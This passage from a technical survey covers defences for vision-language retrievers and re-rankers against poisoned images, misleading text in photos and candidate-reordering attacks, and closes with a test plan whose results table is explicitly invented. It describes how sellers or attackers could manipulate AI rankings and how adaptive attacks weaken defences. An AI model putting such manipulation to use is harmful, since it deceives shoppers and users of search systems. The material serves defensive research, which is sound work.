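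Speed is the main obstacle to using DC-4 during a search. One pass over a shop page took 1.05 seconds, compared with 45.6 for the original 200-step method. The defence combined four passes for shop pages and 20 for photographs with text. Run one after another, these would take about 4 seconds for a shop page and 28 for a photograph with text. A shop could avoid the delay by cleaning each photograph once, at upload, but this would change the embedding of every product. AgenticPure starts from a finished page and does not measure the effect on retrieval.

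### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. At each training step, an attack such as PGD alters the training images, and the model learns to process them correctly anyway. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), TeCoA was the first method to apply this to CLIP, in 2023. FARE, which came later, trains the encoder to give an altered image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one:

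$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's best perturbation δ within the budget ε. The outer minimum adjusts the new encoder f<sub>θ</sub> to stay close to the original encoder f<sub>0</sub> under that perturbation. Because the embeddings change little, an operator can swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) takes the same approach, hardening CLIP once and then using it in the open VLM LLaVA.

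Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. They took encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images from the start, using image-text data from across the web, and trained LLaVA to work with them. Under strong white-box attacks, question-answering accuracy was on average 11.7% higher than with encoders such as FARE, and captions scored 28 points higher on CIDEr, which measures how closely they match human-written ones. Training the whole VLM on attacked images added another 4.3% in accuracy and 1.9 CIDEr points.

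When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model performed worse on both clean and attacked images. An operator who wants to harden a re-ranker this way would therefore need to start with a robust encoder.

These white-box attacks use the hardened model's own gradients, so they count as adaptive. But they test captions and answers, while a re-ranker has to separate near-identical products, where losing a little detail could harm its rankings. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests on natural variations in images. Hardened retrievers can also let poisoned images through. In the Collisio experiments, FARE kept these images out of first place much better than out of the top five, where a re-ranker would find them.

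### Adding trained prompts to the retriever

Retraining a large encoder takes a lot of compute, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists prompt tuning among the alternatives. In prompt tuning, the operator freezes the encoder and trains only a few extra vectors, which the encoder processes along with the image or text. Liu, Lai and colleagues used this method in *DSPrompt* (2026) to protect the retriever in multimodal retrieval-augmented generation.

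DSPrompt adds one, two or four of these vectors to each layer, with more in the deeper layers, where the model forms the match between image and text. The vectors make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. During training, an attacker repeatedly builds new poisoned items against the current retriever, with a budget of about 13/255, while the defender adjusts the vectors to rank those items lower. Another part of the objective keeps clean embeddings near their original values. Hubness correction adjusts the scores instead and leaves the embeddings unchanged.

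Liu and colleagues tested three attacks. Only PoisonedEye resembles the attack used in training. It moves an image towards the centre of a category so that many queries about that category return it. The last column shows how often the defended system gave the same answer as an undefended system with no poisoned items.

| Attack and dataset | Poisoned item ranked first | Attacker's answer given | Same answer as without poison |
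|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, places | 82.3% → 6.7% | 81.2% → 6.7% | 93.2% |
| PoisonedEye, objects | 71.4% → 4.4% | 62.7% → 4.4% | 95.4% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, global attack | 73.0% → 0.3% | 87.0% → 0.6% | 80.2% |
| Poisoned-MRAG | 100% → 18.0% | 60.0% → 12.0% | 70.0% |

The defence almost eliminated the global attack that had filled Ha and colleagues' candidate lists, although it had not been trained on that attack. It was less effective against Poisoned-MRAG, where about three answers in ten still differed from those of a clean system. In the global test, the items it retrieved were also noticeably less similar to the queries than the original ones, as measured by the original encoder.

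Liu and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible, but their timings show the average query time rising from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds. They tested the attacks as originally designed, so the results do not show how well the finished retriever would resist new images built by an attacker who had a copy of it.

### Neutralising misleading words in a picture

Pixel cleaning does little against a readable label, because a good purifier is supposed to preserve text. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) developed a defence for this case in *QuISE*. They first compared two ways of changing misleading words in 600 images. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the words raised two VLMs' average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%. Removing the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

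QuISE therefore replaces the words. The VLM reads the text in the picture and picks out the parts that might affect its answer. QuISE then makes two copies of the picture, each with different replacement words that have nothing to do with the question or the scene, and asks the question again for both:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 = y_2 \text{ and both are valid} \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

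y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are the answers from the edited copies, and y<sub>0</sub> is the answer from the original. The rule protects questions that depend on real text. If a user asks for the name on a street sign and the two copies show different names, the answers disagree and QuISE keeps the original.

On 8,558 attacked images, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 72.7% to 85.8%. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and introduced errors in at most about 1% of the answers that were already right. A much simpler defence, asking the VLM to look out for suspicious text, corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors the attacks caused.

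QuISE reduced performance on tasks that require reading, but not on ordinary object recognition. With Qwen2.5-VL, it kept about 80% of the original performance on questions about real text in photographs. A version with only one edited copy kept 40%, so the agreement rule makes a large difference.

Lu and colleagues did not test QuISE in a re-ranker, and its safeguard could fail in a pointwise one. If the question is whether a can contains chicken corn chowder and the label is the only clue, both edited copies would lose the product's name and could produce "no". The agreement rule would then accept that answer over a correct "yes". QuISE would also need three scores per candidate instead of one, plus further calls to find the text and check the replacements. Lu and colleagues report no running times and no attack designed around the agreement rule.

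### Using the source as evidence

No published defence appears to have been both designed for a VLM re-ranker and tested on one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, an August 2026 survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues, names one defence at the re-ranking stage, GRADA, which compares retrieved text passages with one another to rank suspicious ones lower. Ordinary re-ranking also removes some poisoned text, although the adaptive attack in *SilentRetrieval* recovered about half of what it had lost.

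A re-ranker can also take into account where an item came from. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a reliability value for its type of source:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

The value λ was 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A false AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.27, while a journal article with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.475.

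The collection held 120 text documents about health, ten of them false. Over ten queries, the average share of false documents in the top five fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places. Four queries, on vaccines and antibiotic resistance, each lost one false document. Two others, on cancer screening and treatment, each gained one, and the other four did not change. Under this rule, a document can overtake another only if its source has a higher value, so the two gains probably came from false user posts passing harmless pages of a lower-rated type.

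The method improved relevance more than security. It raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72 and requires one extra multiplication per candidate. Its effect on false documents was too small to establish with ten queries. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried a simple adaptive attack, false documents with forged source labels, and found these harder to suppress. A marketplace could rate sellers in the same way, but only if sellers cannot choose or buy their own rating.

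### Making the order of candidates matter less

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to protect listwise re-rankers from their reordering attack. The table shows ranking quality and the share of chosen items that the attacker moved into the top five.

| Re-ranker | Films, nDCG@10 | Films, promoted | Books, nDCG@10 | Books, promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listwise | 0.829 | 12.0% | 0.618 | 48.0% |
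| Trained on shuffled lists | 0.849 | 11.7% | – | – |
| Trained to score shuffled lists alike | 0.777 | 0.7% | 0.552 | 6.7% |
| Built to ignore order | 0.784 | 0% | 0.510 | 0% |
| Average over 20 orders | 0.848 | about 0%, inferred | – | – |

Training on shuffled lists improved the ranking but not security. An explicit penalty for scoring the same list differently in two orders worked, as did a model that cannot use the order at all. The latter design comes from *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), where it was meant to make recommendations more stable rather than to resist attacks. Telling the model to ignore the order had no useful effect in any of five wordings, with success rates between 12.0% and 13.0%.

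Averaging over 20 orders also improved the ranking, but it multiplies the computation by 20. Zhang and colleagues did not attack this version and inferred its near-zero rate from the way averaged scores behave. The operator could instead shuffle each list once, which takes less computation. In the film test, a single random order lifted only 2.3% of the chosen items into the top five, compared with 12.0% when the attacker could pick the best of 50 orders.

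None of these defences helps against an altered photograph or description. Even the pointwise re-ranker, which is unaffected by item order, put 15.7% of the chosen items in the top five for films because it misjudged their content.

### Replacement tests and agreement

Some re-rankers contain checks that look like defences. Under the rule Sun and colleagues used for video search, a challenger could replace the current first result only if Gemini 3.1 Pro found a decisive error in that result and scored the challenger more than five points higher. Finally, two separate judgments had to agree on the same replacement. Both came from Gemini in different roles, so an image that misled the model once might well do so again.

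A rule like this makes it harder for a poisoned item to move up to first place. But if retrieval already ranks a poisoned image first, as it often does with hub images, the correct item can replace it only when the model detects a decisive error. Sun and colleagues built the system for accuracy and did not test it against an attacker.

Agreement between different models has somewhat better support. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, using separate VLMs for re-ranking and answering largely stopped the single-image attack, but not the five-pair one. The table separates the design choices that researchers have tested against attacks from those they have tested only for accuracy or cost.

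| Design choice | Original purpose | Tested against an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Source-reliability values | security and relevance | yes, in text, including forged labels |
| Model built to ignore order | stable rankings | yes, in text, by reordering only |
| Penalty for order-dependent scores | security | yes, in text, by reordering only |
| Average over shuffled orders | ranking quality | **no**, result inferred |
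| Average of several ratings per image | accuracy | **no** |
| One-against-one replacement | accuracy | **no** |
| Two judgments by one model | accuracy | **no** |
| Re-ranking only when two retrievers disagree | lower cost | **no** |

### A test plan for a ten-item re-ranker

Suppose a shop's retriever passes ten products to a VLM re-ranker, which picks three to show the shopper. The shop wants to know whether cleaning photographs at upload would stop sellers from manipulating the ranking. To test this, it selects 400 searches and, for each, one target product that normally reaches the list of ten but not the top three.

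As a baseline before any attack, the tester runs all 400 searches on unaltered photographs, with and without the defence. The report should give recall@10, nDCG@10, the share of searches with the right product first, and the time per query. It should also give how often the targets reach the top three by chance when the candidates arrive in a new order, because this order sensitivity very closely predicted the success of reordering attacks across the 24 combinations of model and dataset in *Ranked by Position*. If the defence lowers accuracy, the tester should find a JPEG setting that lowers it by the same amount and include that setting in every later test.

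Next, in the frozen-list test, the tester swaps in the altered photograph and leaves the other nine candidates unchanged. The attacker should prepare the photograph using different competitors from those in the test, and the tester should shuffle the list several times. The report should give the share of targets that reach the top three and the share that reach first place, not just the average change in rank.

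**End-to-end test.** The tester then uploads the altered photograph, lets the shop clean and embed it, and runs the search again. The tester should report how many targets enter the list of ten and how many of those reach the top three, both as fractions of the original 400.

In the final, adaptive test, the attacker learns how the defence works and prepares new photographs to pass through the same full pipeline, raising both the retriever's similarity and the re-ranker's score. If the cleaning is random, the attack should average over many random draws. The tester should run the attack until more steps stop helping, then raise the perturbation budget. An attack that still fails with very large changes is probably faulty, in which case its failure is not evidence that the defence works. The report should state the attacker's access, budget and computing time.

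Invented results for this shop might look like this:

| Test | Defence | Targets on the list of ten | Targets in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | off | 400 | 12 |
| Baseline | on | 392 | 14 |
| Frozen list, unaware attacker | off | 400 (fixed) | 240 |
| Frozen list, unaware attacker | on | 400 (fixed) | 70 |
| End-to-end, unaware attacker | off | 320 | 200 |
| End-to-end, unaware attacker | on | 340 | 60 |
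| End-to-end, adaptive attacker | on | 330 | 150 |

The defence cuts the number of promoted products from 200 to 60 (70%) against the unaware attacker, but only to 150 (25%) against the adaptive attacker. The 25% figure should lead the report. The defence also lets slightly more altered products onto the list, 340 instead of 320, an increase that the frozen-list test would not have detected. This could happen if cleaning removes a pattern that had been hurting the product's match with the query.

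Such a result is less precise when the test is small. With 400 searches, the adaptive success rate of 37.5% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. AgenticPure's adaptive test used 60 pages, so the 95% confidence interval for DC-4's accuracy of 57.5% is 45% to 70%.
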